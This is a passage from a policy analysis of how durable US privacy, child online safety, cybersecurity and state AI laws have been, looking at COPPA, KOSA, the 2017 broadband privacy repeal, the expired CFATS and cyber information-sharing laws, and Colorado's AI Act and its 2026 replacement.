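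The more common criticism is that COPPA has survived but covers too little. EdScoop's *With bipartisan support, Do Not Track Kids legislation returns in Congress* notes that Congress passed the law the year Google was founded, before Facebook, Twitter or the iPhone existed. The FTC can update the rule for new kinds of data, but it cannot change two limits in the statute.

According to ProPublica's *S.2326*, the bill that Bryan and McCain introduced would have set privacy rules for children under 16 and required parental consent for those under 13. The final law covered only children under 13. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the law in the House and is now a senator, told The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that he had known 13 was too young but could not get anything better.

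The other is the requirement that a general-interest website actually know that a user is a child. A company that doesn't ask for users' ages, or accepts whatever birth date they enter, can usually say that it did not know, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Many social media companies forbid children under 13 to open accounts, but many children open them anyway.

COPPA therefore counts as durable, since its central duty still applies and the FTC still enforces it. It is less clear whether the sponsors deserve the credit. Few people wanted to defend collecting a nine-year-old's home address without asking a parent, and the companies with the most to lose from a stricter law found this one tolerable. Bryan left the Senate in 2001 and McCain died in 2018, so neither was in the Senate to defend the law when Trump froze the 2025 amendment.

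### Bills to extend children's protections

Markey has tried to close these gaps since 2011, when he and Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, introduced the Do Not Track Kids Act in the House. Its successor is COPPA 2.0, which Markey sponsors with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. It would extend the law to teenagers aged 13 to 16, who could give their own consent (The Washington Times, 2026). It would also ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers and let users erase their data (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate*, 2026).

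COPPA 2.0 has often come close to passing. LegiScan's *US SB1418* lists 14 Democrats, 8 Republicans and an independent as sponsors of the 2023 version. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, together with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), but the House did not vote on either. Senators Edward Markey and Bill Cassidy reintroduced the bill in March 2025, with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, as an original cosponsor. The Senate passed it again on March 5, 2026, this time by unanimous consent, according to Markey's office (2026).

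House Republicans introduced their own version in November 2025. It differs from the Senate bill on what a company must know about a user's age. The Senate bill would require a company to act if circumstances fairly implied that the user was a child. The House bill would keep the "actual knowledge" standard for smaller companies and hold larger platforms responsible only if they willfully disregarded information about a user's age, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

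Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. It would impose a duty of care on social media platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders and depression. Supporters want companies to be legally responsible for how they design their products, but free-speech groups fear that companies would protect themselves by removing lawful material.

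The House has instead passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, sponsored by Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill calls only for platforms to have "reasonable policies" on a list of harms such as threats of violence and sexual exploitation. The committee approved it in March 2026 with only Republican votes. Guthrie then negotiated with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who won data privacy protections for minors, a registry of data brokers and permission for states to pass stricter laws. The House passed the result 267–117 on June 29, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports. Because the bill came up under suspension of the rules, it needed 256 of the 384 votes cast and could hardly have passed without the deal with Pallone.

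Pallone got these concessions three months after the committee vote on the KIDS Act split along party lines. A coalition would have dismissed the bill as partisan if it had relied on that vote, and would have expected KOSA to go further than it has if it had relied on KOSA's original sponsors.

Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, in a package that would also require AI companies to add safeguards for children who use chatbots. Blumenthal later asked the full Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In October, members of each chamber still described the duty of care as a red line, according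 to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

As with the cloning bans, each side includes members of both parties. Paul's objection alone would not stop KOSA if Senate leaders gave it floor time, since a bill that got 91 votes in 2024 could probably get 60. The House is the bigger obstacle, and Republican and Democratic senators are on the same side against the House.

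Some House members want a different approach. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, proposed banning social media accounts for children under 16, then replaced the ban in September with a requirement for parental consent to data processing. A subcommittee approved the change over Democratic opposition. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that Pallone said the requirement contradicted the KIDS Act and could expose teenagers in unsafe homes by letting parents download their data. Later that month, Houchin introduced a new ban with Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat.

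Any of these bills not enacted by January 2027 will expire, and the new Democratic majorities may not settle the dispute. Pallone, who would normally become chair of his committee, has defended the House approach, arguing that states could still impose a duty of care.

### The broadband privacy rules

Internet providers can see much of what their customers do online. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. This removed providers from the FTC's authority, so the FCC wrote privacy rules of its own. It adopted them on October 27, 2016, twelve days before the presidential election, with three Democrats in favor and two Republicans against.

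Providers would have needed a customer's permission to use or share sensitive information, including location, browsing history and the content of messages. They could have used less sensitive information, such as email addresses, unless the customer opted out, according to Causes' *Should an FCC Rule Imposing Data Privacy Requirements on Internet Service Providers*. Republicans argued that the rules were costly and confusing, and that they held providers to a stricter standard than companies such as Google.

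Congress overturned the rules under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it reject agency rules quickly. An agency must first send each new rule to Congress. Members then have about 60 days, counting only days when Congress is in session, to introduce a joint resolution disapproving the rule. If a Senate committee does not act on the resolution within 20 days, 30 senators can bring it out of committee. The Senate cannot amend the resolution and can debate it for no more than ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster.

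The resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber, and the president can sign or veto it. Once the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless a new statute allows it.

Presidents rarely sign repeals of rules that their own appointees wrote, so the act is useful mainly after the presidency changes parties. If an agency finishes a rule too late in a session for Congress to have its full 60 days, the act gives members a new period the next year. In 2017, this allowed Congress to target rules that agencies had finished after about mid-June 2016. Before 2017, Congress had successfully used the act only once, according to Consumer Reports.

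Senator Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, sponsored the resolution against the broadband rules. LegiScan's *Votes* lists 25 Republican sponsors and no Democrats.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 27, 2016 | FCC adopts the rules, 3–2 |
| December 2, 2016 | Government publishes them |
| March 23, 2017 | Senate passes the resolution, 50–48 |
| March 28, 2017 | House passes it, 215–205 |
| April 3, 2017 | President Trump signs it |

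Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned in the House debate that voting for repeal would free broadband providers from all rules on user privacy, according to the Congressional Record (2017). TechFreedom, a think tank that supported repeal, predicted that the FCC would soon return oversight of providers' privacy practices to the FTC. The FCC voted to do so that December, but the FTC has no rule that requires providers to get permission before using a customer's browsing history. The repeal cancelled a consent requirement that had not yet taken effect.

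Party sponsorship does not by itself explain why the cross-party COPPA lasted and the one-party broadband policy did not, because COPPA is a statute and the broadband policy was a rule. If Congress had put the same broadband duties into a statute in 2016, a separate bill to repeal them would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Review Act let the new majority repeal the rule with 50.

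The rule had other weaknesses. If the FCC had finished it six months earlier, Congress could not have used the fast procedure in 2017, but the commission's new Republican majority could still have repealed it through rulemaking. In December 2017 the FCC reversed the reclassification of broadband that the rule depended on. No legislator had sponsored the rule, and companies had not yet spent much to comply with it.

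Some Republican support might still have saved the rule from Congress. Fifteen House Republicans voted against the resolution, and if six more had joined them, it would have failed 209–211. The backing of even one Republican FCC commissioner might have attracted those six votes, although the commission's new majority could still have repealed the rule.

The resolution fits poorly with the claim about sponsorship. It became law without a single Democratic vote and has lasted nine years. Democrats did not repeal it in 2021 or 2022, when they held the presidency and both chambers. Marsha Blackburn, then a House member, led the debate in favor of it (Congressional Record, 2017). She is now the lead Republican behind KOSA, which would put far more demanding duties on a different set of internet companies.

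### The comprehensive bills

The US has separate federal privacy laws for subjects such as medical records and children's data, but no general one. Members of both parties led two recent attempts to pass one and broadly agreed on what companies should do with personal data. Both attempts failed, mostly because of disputes over state laws and over who could sue a company.

Many businesses want federal law to preempt, or replace, state privacy laws so that they can follow one set of rules nationwide. Most Republicans agree. Many Democrats want federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Democrats also want a federal right for individuals to sue companies, because the FTC is too small to pursue every violation. Businesses fear that this would lead to costly class actions over minor mistakes. Both bills included versions of an obvious compromise, which was to give businesses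 preemption in exchange for some right to sue.

Pallone introduced the first of these bills, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, in June 2022 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, then the senior Republican on Energy and Commerce, and another member from each party. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for specific purposes, a principle known as data minimization. It would have displaced most state privacy laws, with exceptions that included Illinois's law on biometric data. Individuals could have sued, but only after a two-year delay and usually after notifying the government.

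The committee approved the bill 53–2 in July. Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were Democrats from California. The state's voters had strengthened its privacy law in a 2020 referendum and created an agency to enforce it. That agency and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the bill. On September 1 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, said it did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Neither chamber voted on it.

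California's resistance resembles what Patashnik describes, although here people with a stake in an existing state policy helped to block a federal one. California had officials who enforced its law and residents who would lose rights under the federal bill. An original Republican cosponsor could not resolve an objection from California Democrats.

The second attempt dealt with one of these obstacles by including Cantwell. She and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act in April 2024. The chairs' agreement added to the momentum behind privacy bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Senate and House Support for Children's Online Privacy Legislation* (2024). Like the 2022 bill, the draft would have displaced most state laws, but it gave individuals a stronger right to sue.

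This time the main resistance came from Republicans. House leaders objected to the draft, particularly to allowing private lawsuits. Its sponsors tried to save it in June by removing sections on civil rights and on the use of algorithms in important decisions, but this lost them the support of civil rights groups and some Democrats. The committee canceled its markup on June 27, shortly before it was due to begin. McMorris Rodgers retired from Congress the following January.

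The two chairs agreed with each other, but neither could win over her party's other decision-makers. The concessions on lawsuits that won Cantwell's support also gave Republican leaders a reason to stop the bill. Cross-party sponsorship can show what the sponsor will accept, but not whether a Speaker or a large state's delegation would agree.

House Republicans then wrote a bill on their own. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, led the party's privacy working group and sponsors the resulting SECURE Data Act. Among other aims, the group wanted a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

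| Bill | Leading authors | State laws | Private lawsuits | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Pallone (D), McMorris Rodgers (R) | Displaces most, with exceptions | Yes, after two years and with limits | House committee approved it 53–2 |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | McMorris Rodgers (R), Cantwell (D) | Displaces most, with exceptions | Yes | House committee canceled its markup |
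| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Joyce (R) | Displaces all that relate to its provisions | No | House subcommittee held a hearing in June 2026 |

The new bill would let people delete their data, correct errors and opt out of targeted advertising and data sales. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. Otherwise, they could collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed. At the June hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called this standard a step back from the earlier bipartisan bills. She said a company could justify almost any collection by mentioning it in a privacy policy that few people read.

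Supporters replied that 22 states now have privacy laws, which confuse businesses and leave people in the other states with less protection. Pallone answered that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end Californians' ability to make every data broker delete their records with one request. Some Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida said people should have to opt in before companies could share their data.

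Delay has made the dispute over preemption harder to settle. At the end of 2018, California was the only state with a comprehensive privacy law. Five states had passed one by the time the House committee voted in July 2022, and there are now 22 such laws. Each new law gives companies another reason to want a single federal standard, but it also adds to the number of residents and officials who could lose something under one. Congress could probably have set a single standard in 2018 with less political opposition than it would face in replacing 22 laws now. A similar disagreement over preemption has already complicated Congress's work on AI.

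The SECURE Data Act might have passed the House with Republican votes alone, but it would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. From January 2027 it would need them in both chambers. Its sponsors have so far given Democrats neither a right for individuals to sue nor room for stricter state laws.

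## Laws backed by both parties that expired

A law with a sunset date can end without any vote to repeal it. Two security laws with support from both parties have expired since 2023, although few legislators wanted either to end. One set security rules for chemical plants, and Congress has not revived it. The other, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, has lapsed twice, and Congress now extends it a few months at a time.

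### The cyber information-sharing law

A company that finds hackers in its network can warn others what to look for, such as a malicious website or a new technique, but it may keep quiet if it fears lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share such information with the government or each other. They must first remove personal details, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The legal protection is the part of the law that has to last, because sharing is voluntary.

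Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote the bill with the committee's senior Democrat, Dianne Feinstein of California. The committee approved it 14–1 in March 2015. In April, the House voted 307–116 for a similar bill, which Devin Nunes, a California Republican, sponsored with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The Senate passed Burr and Feinstein's bill 74–21 in October, a few months after the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of millions of federal employees. Congressional leaders put the final text in a year-end spending act, which President Obama signed in December.

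Critics worried mainly about privacy. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, concerns about the act's powers were serious enough for Congress to add a sunset. The act would expire on September 30, 2025, unless Congress renewed it.

Burr left the Senate in January 2023 and Feinstein died that September, but the law still had many supporters. In 2025 Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to extend it through fiscal 2035. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved its own bill with the same end date. The White House also wanted a ten-year extension, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

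The main obstacle was Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and canceled a meeting at which Peters expected it to take up the renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul would support a long extension if it came with his amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's attempts to influence content moderation under President Biden. The agency and the law share the initials CISA, and Peters has accused Paul of conflating them. Trump administration officials say they have already ended the work Paul objects to and have asked Congress for a simple extension.

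The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on schedule, and a government shutdown began the next day (Goodwin, *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain*, 2025). Since then, Congress has extended the law only through spending acts.

| Extension signed | Time without the law | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | Six weeks | January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | A few days | September 30, 2026 |
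| September 2, 2026 | None | December 11, 2026 |

Paul has not stopped these short extensions, probably because few senators would risk a shutdown over one provision. Supporters want to put a long extension in the annual defense bill. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill includes one, but the Senate version does not.

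Obernolte and Trahan instead included an extension of the cyber law in their June 2026 draft AI bill. The draft would have extended the law through fiscal 2035 and preempted state laws for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The extension gave businesses another reason to support the AI bill, but it could also have given Paul a reason to oppose it.

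Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*, reports that House appropriators released a stopgap bill on December 8 that would move the cyber information-sharing law's end date to March 19, 2027. Democrats will control the Senate by then, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who cosponsored Peters's first ten-year bill, will probably replace Paul as committee chair.

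The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. Companies that already share have agreements and equipment in place, so a short gap is less likely to stop them than to deter a newcomer, which must still justify the initial expense.

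### Security at chemical plants

Terrorists could steal or release the chemicals at some industrial plants. In 2006, after several states had begun regulating security at these plants, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to do so nationally for three years, under section 550 of the department's yearly spending act. Shea (2014), in *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, describes how Congress kept extending the resulting program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, through later spending acts.

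In July 2014 the House passed a bill to make the CFATS program permanent. The version that became law that December lasted only four years. Congress then renewed the program in January 2019, again in March 2020 as part of a coronavirus relief act, and again that July. President Trump signed the July renewal one day before the program would have ended, according to HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*. The new end date was July 27, 2023.

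The next renewal had early sponsors from both parties. Peters introduced a five-year extension with another Democrat, Tom Carper of Delaware, and two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and James Lankford of Oklahoma. The Chamber of Commerce, the American Chemistry Council and large chemical companies supported it. In the House, Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, sponsored a two-year extension, which passed 409–1 on July 25.

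On July 26, with two days left and the Senate debating the defense bill, Peters asked for unanimous consent to pass the House bill immediately, and Paul objected. "I am actually for it", Paul said of having terrorism standards, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). But he complained that the program duplicated other agencies' work, that the committee had held no hearings on it, and that plants would protect their own property anyway. He offered to let the bill through if the Senate added his proposal to check every new bill for duplication of existing programs. Peters refused because other committees had concerns about that proposal. Adding it would also have required another House vote on the bill.

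Senators left for their August recess, and the program expired. It had covered about 3,200 plants that the department considered high-risk. Each had to meet 18 security standards, on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Quartz reported that they had been making about 160 inspections a month. According to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can no longer inspect plants under the program, require them to report dangerous chemicals or make them follow their security plans.

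Companies also lost a way to check workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. The program had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, according to department figures in *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Paul may be right that most plants would have fences without a federal rule, but companies cannot search the watchlist themselves.

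The program has not returned. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked the Senate that September to pass the House bill, and Lee later tried to add a renewal to the defense bill. The agency has since lost much of what it would need to restart the program. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and it no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. GAO recommended that the department offer voluntary vetting, but the department disagreed, saying it no longer had the program's legal framework. The agency told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security.

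### How a sunset reverses the default

The hurdles that protect a permanent law from repeal work against a law with a sunset, because its opponents only need to delay renewal past the deadline. One senator can often do this because the Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent. A single objection forces leaders to schedule a debate and perhaps a cloture vote, which can take a week. The chemical program's supporters had only one day left. Senate leaders could still have made time for the bill in the autumn, and since it had 409 votes in the House, it would probably have had 60 in the Senate. They evidently had other priorities. Cosponsorship shows that a member approves of a bill, but not how much floor time the member's party would give it.

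An expiration date also gives legislators leverage to demand unrelated provisions. Paul said he would accept both laws in return for provisions on other subjects. A permanent law gives a senator little such leverage because it stays in force without a renewal vote.

Laws that need renewing more often are more likely to lapse. Suppose each renewal has a 95% chance of passing on time. To stay continuously in force for 20 years, a law that needs renewing every year must pass 19 renewals, and it has a 38% chance of doing so. A law that needs renewing every five years must pass only three, and it has an 86% chance. In practice, lapses are often temporary, as with the cyber law and the renewals of the nuclear liability law, but they can last, as with the chemical program.

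A law's end date also affects how easily it can be renewed. The chemical program survived its early deadlines partly because Congress renewed it in spending acts, as it does the Dickey–Wicker rider. According to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2023), the 2023 House bill originally had an end date that would have let Congress include later renewals in spending bills again, but a committee changed it to July. The cyber law's end dates do line up with spending deadlines, which has made its short extensions easier to pass but also meant that the law lapsed when Congress failed to fund the government.

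Legislators can limit the effects of a lapse by letting existing arrangements continue. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from US companies, expired earlier in 2026. Matishak reports that the surveillance can continue until March 2027, when the last yearly court certification ends. The chemical program had no such provision, and its inspectors lost their powers immediately.

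Opponents of regulation can also add sunsets deliberately. Trump's Executive Order 14270, signed in April 2025, told agencies to put end dates in many energy regulations and allowed extensions of up to five years at a time. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sent a final rule on these end dates for White House review in November 2026. An agency can extend its own rules more easily than Congress can renew a law, but under such an order the rules expire unless the agency keeps extending them.

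### The case for sunsets

A sunset can make it possible to pass a law. Legislators who doubt a bill take a smaller risk in supporting it if it will expire unless Congress renews it. The cyber law's sunset addressed some of the privacy concerns of 2015. In 2006, the three-year limit let Congress regulate chemical plants before settling some difficult questions. In 2014, Congress was still debating whether to cover water treatment plants and whether to make companies consider safer chemicals or processes. Nobody can know whether either law would have passed without an end date.

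The other argument is that a deadline forces Congress to review a law, which is useful when technology changes quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the cyber law's definitions do not specifically address AI or explicitly cover the control systems of power plants and pipelines. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wants a medium-length extension to give Congress time to update them. A review can also reassure the critics who demanded it. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the cyber law.

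The chemical program's deadlines helped at first, and after eight years of temporary authority Congress wrote the fuller law of 2014. By 2023, however, the deadline was preventing a review. Democrats on the House committee proposed ten amendments, including ones to improve training for inspectors and give firefighters and other first responders more information. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023), Donald Payne, a New Jersey Democrat, said Republicans had rejected the amendments only because any change might complicate passage in the Senate. The bill that reached the Senate changed only the year, and Paul objected there that nobody had examined whether the program worked.

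## State AI laws since 2024

States have passed AI laws much faster than Congress, so state laws are an early test of whether having sponsors from both parties protects AI legislation. But the oldest broad state law dates from May 2024, and two years is too short to establish that a law is durable. For example, a 4% annual chance of amendment would leave 92% of laws unchanged after two years, and a 6% chance would leave 88%, a difference too small to detect in a handful of laws. Two years is still long enough for a law to fail, as Colorado's did, and that law's history shows who wanted to change it and what they wanted instead.

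### How Colorado passed its AI Act

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024. The bill covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required the developers of these "high-risk" systems and the organizations that use them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

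The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out what reasonable care involved. Developers had to give their customers the information needed to assess a system's risks and publicly describe how they managed those risks. Organizations using a system had to assess its impact, review it every year, tell people when it was a substantial factor in a decision about them, and let them appeal to a human where feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. These duties were to take effect on February 1, 2026.

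All nine sponsors were Democrats, as LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) shows. The idea, however, came from a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had organized, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Rodriguez worked closely with Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy.

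The Colorado Senate first passed the bill 23–11. On May 8 the House passed an amended version 41–22, and the Senate accepted it 28–7. The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site, reported in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* that about six House Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no, and that one Democrat and six Republicans opposed the final version in the Senate. Republicans held 12 of the 35 Senate seats, so half of them voted for the bill, though none had sponsored it.

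The bill's most important critics were Democrats. As the bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's version. The administration of Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he refused. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill had too few guardrails. Records of the Colorado General Assembly (2024) show that the state's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, also testified against it.

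Some technology companies and industry groups urged Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He signed it on May 17 "with reservations", and in the same letter asked industry and others to help "fine tune" it before it took effect. Almost immediately, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, another Democrat, signed a second letter promising to revise the law, as The Colorado Sun (2026) recounts. Rodriguez, who wrote the law, made this promise nearly two years before anyone had to comply with it.

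### The delay and the replacement

After chairing a task force, Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 in 2025 to clarify definitions and exempt small businesses from some rules. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports that businesses complained that parts of the bill increased their burdens, and that consumer groups had other objections. On May 5, Rodriguez asked a Senate committee to kill the bill, and it voted 5–2 to do so (Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025)). The two members who voted to keep the bill alive were Republicans.

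Three Colorado Democrats in Congress, Senator Michael Bennet and Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, joined a letter that month asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, according to the Kiowa County Press. A last-minute attempt to delay the law failed.

Polis then put the law on the agenda of that August's special session, which he had called mainly to fix the state budget. Legislators introduced four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. A bill by Mark Baisley, a Republican senator, to repeal the 2024 requirements lost 2–3 in committee (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025)).

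Rodriguez offered lighter disclosure rules and told colleagues that he had a deal. The deal collapsed over a late amendment that would have made developers and users jointly liable for harm. Technology companies said that no other state had such a rule and that it would drive AI development out of Colorado. School boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply with the existing law by February. Rodriguez then removed everything from his bill except a delay of the existing law until June 30, 2026, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*.

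The delay passed the House 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. Democrats cast 15 of the 17 votes against it, and several complained that the legislature was giving in to the technology lobby, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 law and the new bill in the House, withdrew her name from the new bill in protest. Several Republicans, including Baisley, had added theirs (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*). The new bill therefore had sponsors from both parties, unlike the 2024 law.

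Polis set up a second working group, which met in private. In March 2026 all its members, including unions, consumer groups and business associations, agreed on a framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee*.

On April 27, before the legislature could act on the framework, a judge paused enforcement of the 2024 law until the court could rule on xAI's planned request to block it (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department had moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, had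 joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Its four lead sponsors were all Democrats. Baisley had joined as a sponsor by May 7, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and about a dozen Republicans appear on the final sponsor list in FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

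The new law removes the general duty to prevent discrimination, along with the impact assessments and yearly reviews. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes what replaced them:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; publish how they manage its risks | Give customers documentation on uses, training data and limits |
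| Organizations using AI | Assess impact, review yearly, run a risk management program | Notify people, and explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| People affected | Can correct data and appeal, with human review where feasible | Can correct data and ask for human review |
| Violations | Attorney general can act | Attorney general must first allow 60 days for a fix, where one is possible, until 2030 |
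| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The central duty of Colorado's 2024 act never applied to anyone. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, that the state never implemented the act.

The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's rules for the new law. In October, Crenshaw asked for at least another year after the final rules appear, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The attorney general's department had so far promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says that it and two other consumer and privacy groups asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding. The xAI suit was still pending when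 Polis signed the replacement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the new law too.

### Who wanted the changes

Partisan conflict explains little of what happened to Colorado's AI law. A Democratic governor asked for changes on the day he signed it, its Democratic author spent two years trying to write them, and Democrats controlled both chambers throughout. The one Republican attempt to repeal the law outright failed in committee.

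Business objections explain much more. According to the Miami Herald, only a few legislators took part in the negotiations, and most of the fighting was between interest groups outside the legislature. Technology companies, investors and other businesses were on one side. Hospitals and schools also took part, because the law covered organizations that use AI as well as those that build it. It therefore had many more potential opponents than a law covering only AI developers would have had.

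Consumer groups and progressive Democrats who supported the law resisted weaker versions in 2025, which helps explain why the original text survived that year. By May 2026 many of them had accepted the compromise. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado backed the new bill alongside the state Chamber of Commerce, while the AFL-CIO's director told legislators that the bill "may be the best we can do right now", as The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports. EPIC (2026) was more critical, saying the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements.

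The lawsuit brought in national party politics, since a Republican administration was challenging a Democratic state's law. The suit probably made a quick replacement more attractive. But the working group had finished its framework a month before the judge paused enforcement, and the promise to revise the law dated from 2024.

A Republican original cosponsor probably would not have saved the 2024 act as Rodriguez wrote it, because Polis would have had the same reservations and companies the same objections. A Republican might have demanded a lighter bill from the start, and Baisley's record suggests that it would have resembled the replacement. He tried to repeal the law in August 2025, then cosponsored the replacement nine months later, saying that industry leaders "can live with this". If Rodriguez had made the same concessions in 2024, Coloradans might have had the right to notice and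 human review a year earlier, but the law still would not have included the duty to prevent discrimination.

### What makes an AI bill partisan

AI policy was less partisan when it was new. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state lawmaking between 2019 and 2022 to find out why and what was beginning to change. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed a survey, a response rate of about 2%. Only a third of the respondents were Democrats, so the figures for Democrats come from roughly 43 respondents.

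Respondents from both parties gave similar answers to general questions. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% chose the view that its social and ethical risks were a major concern. They disagreed more about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's expertise in AI, and they gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

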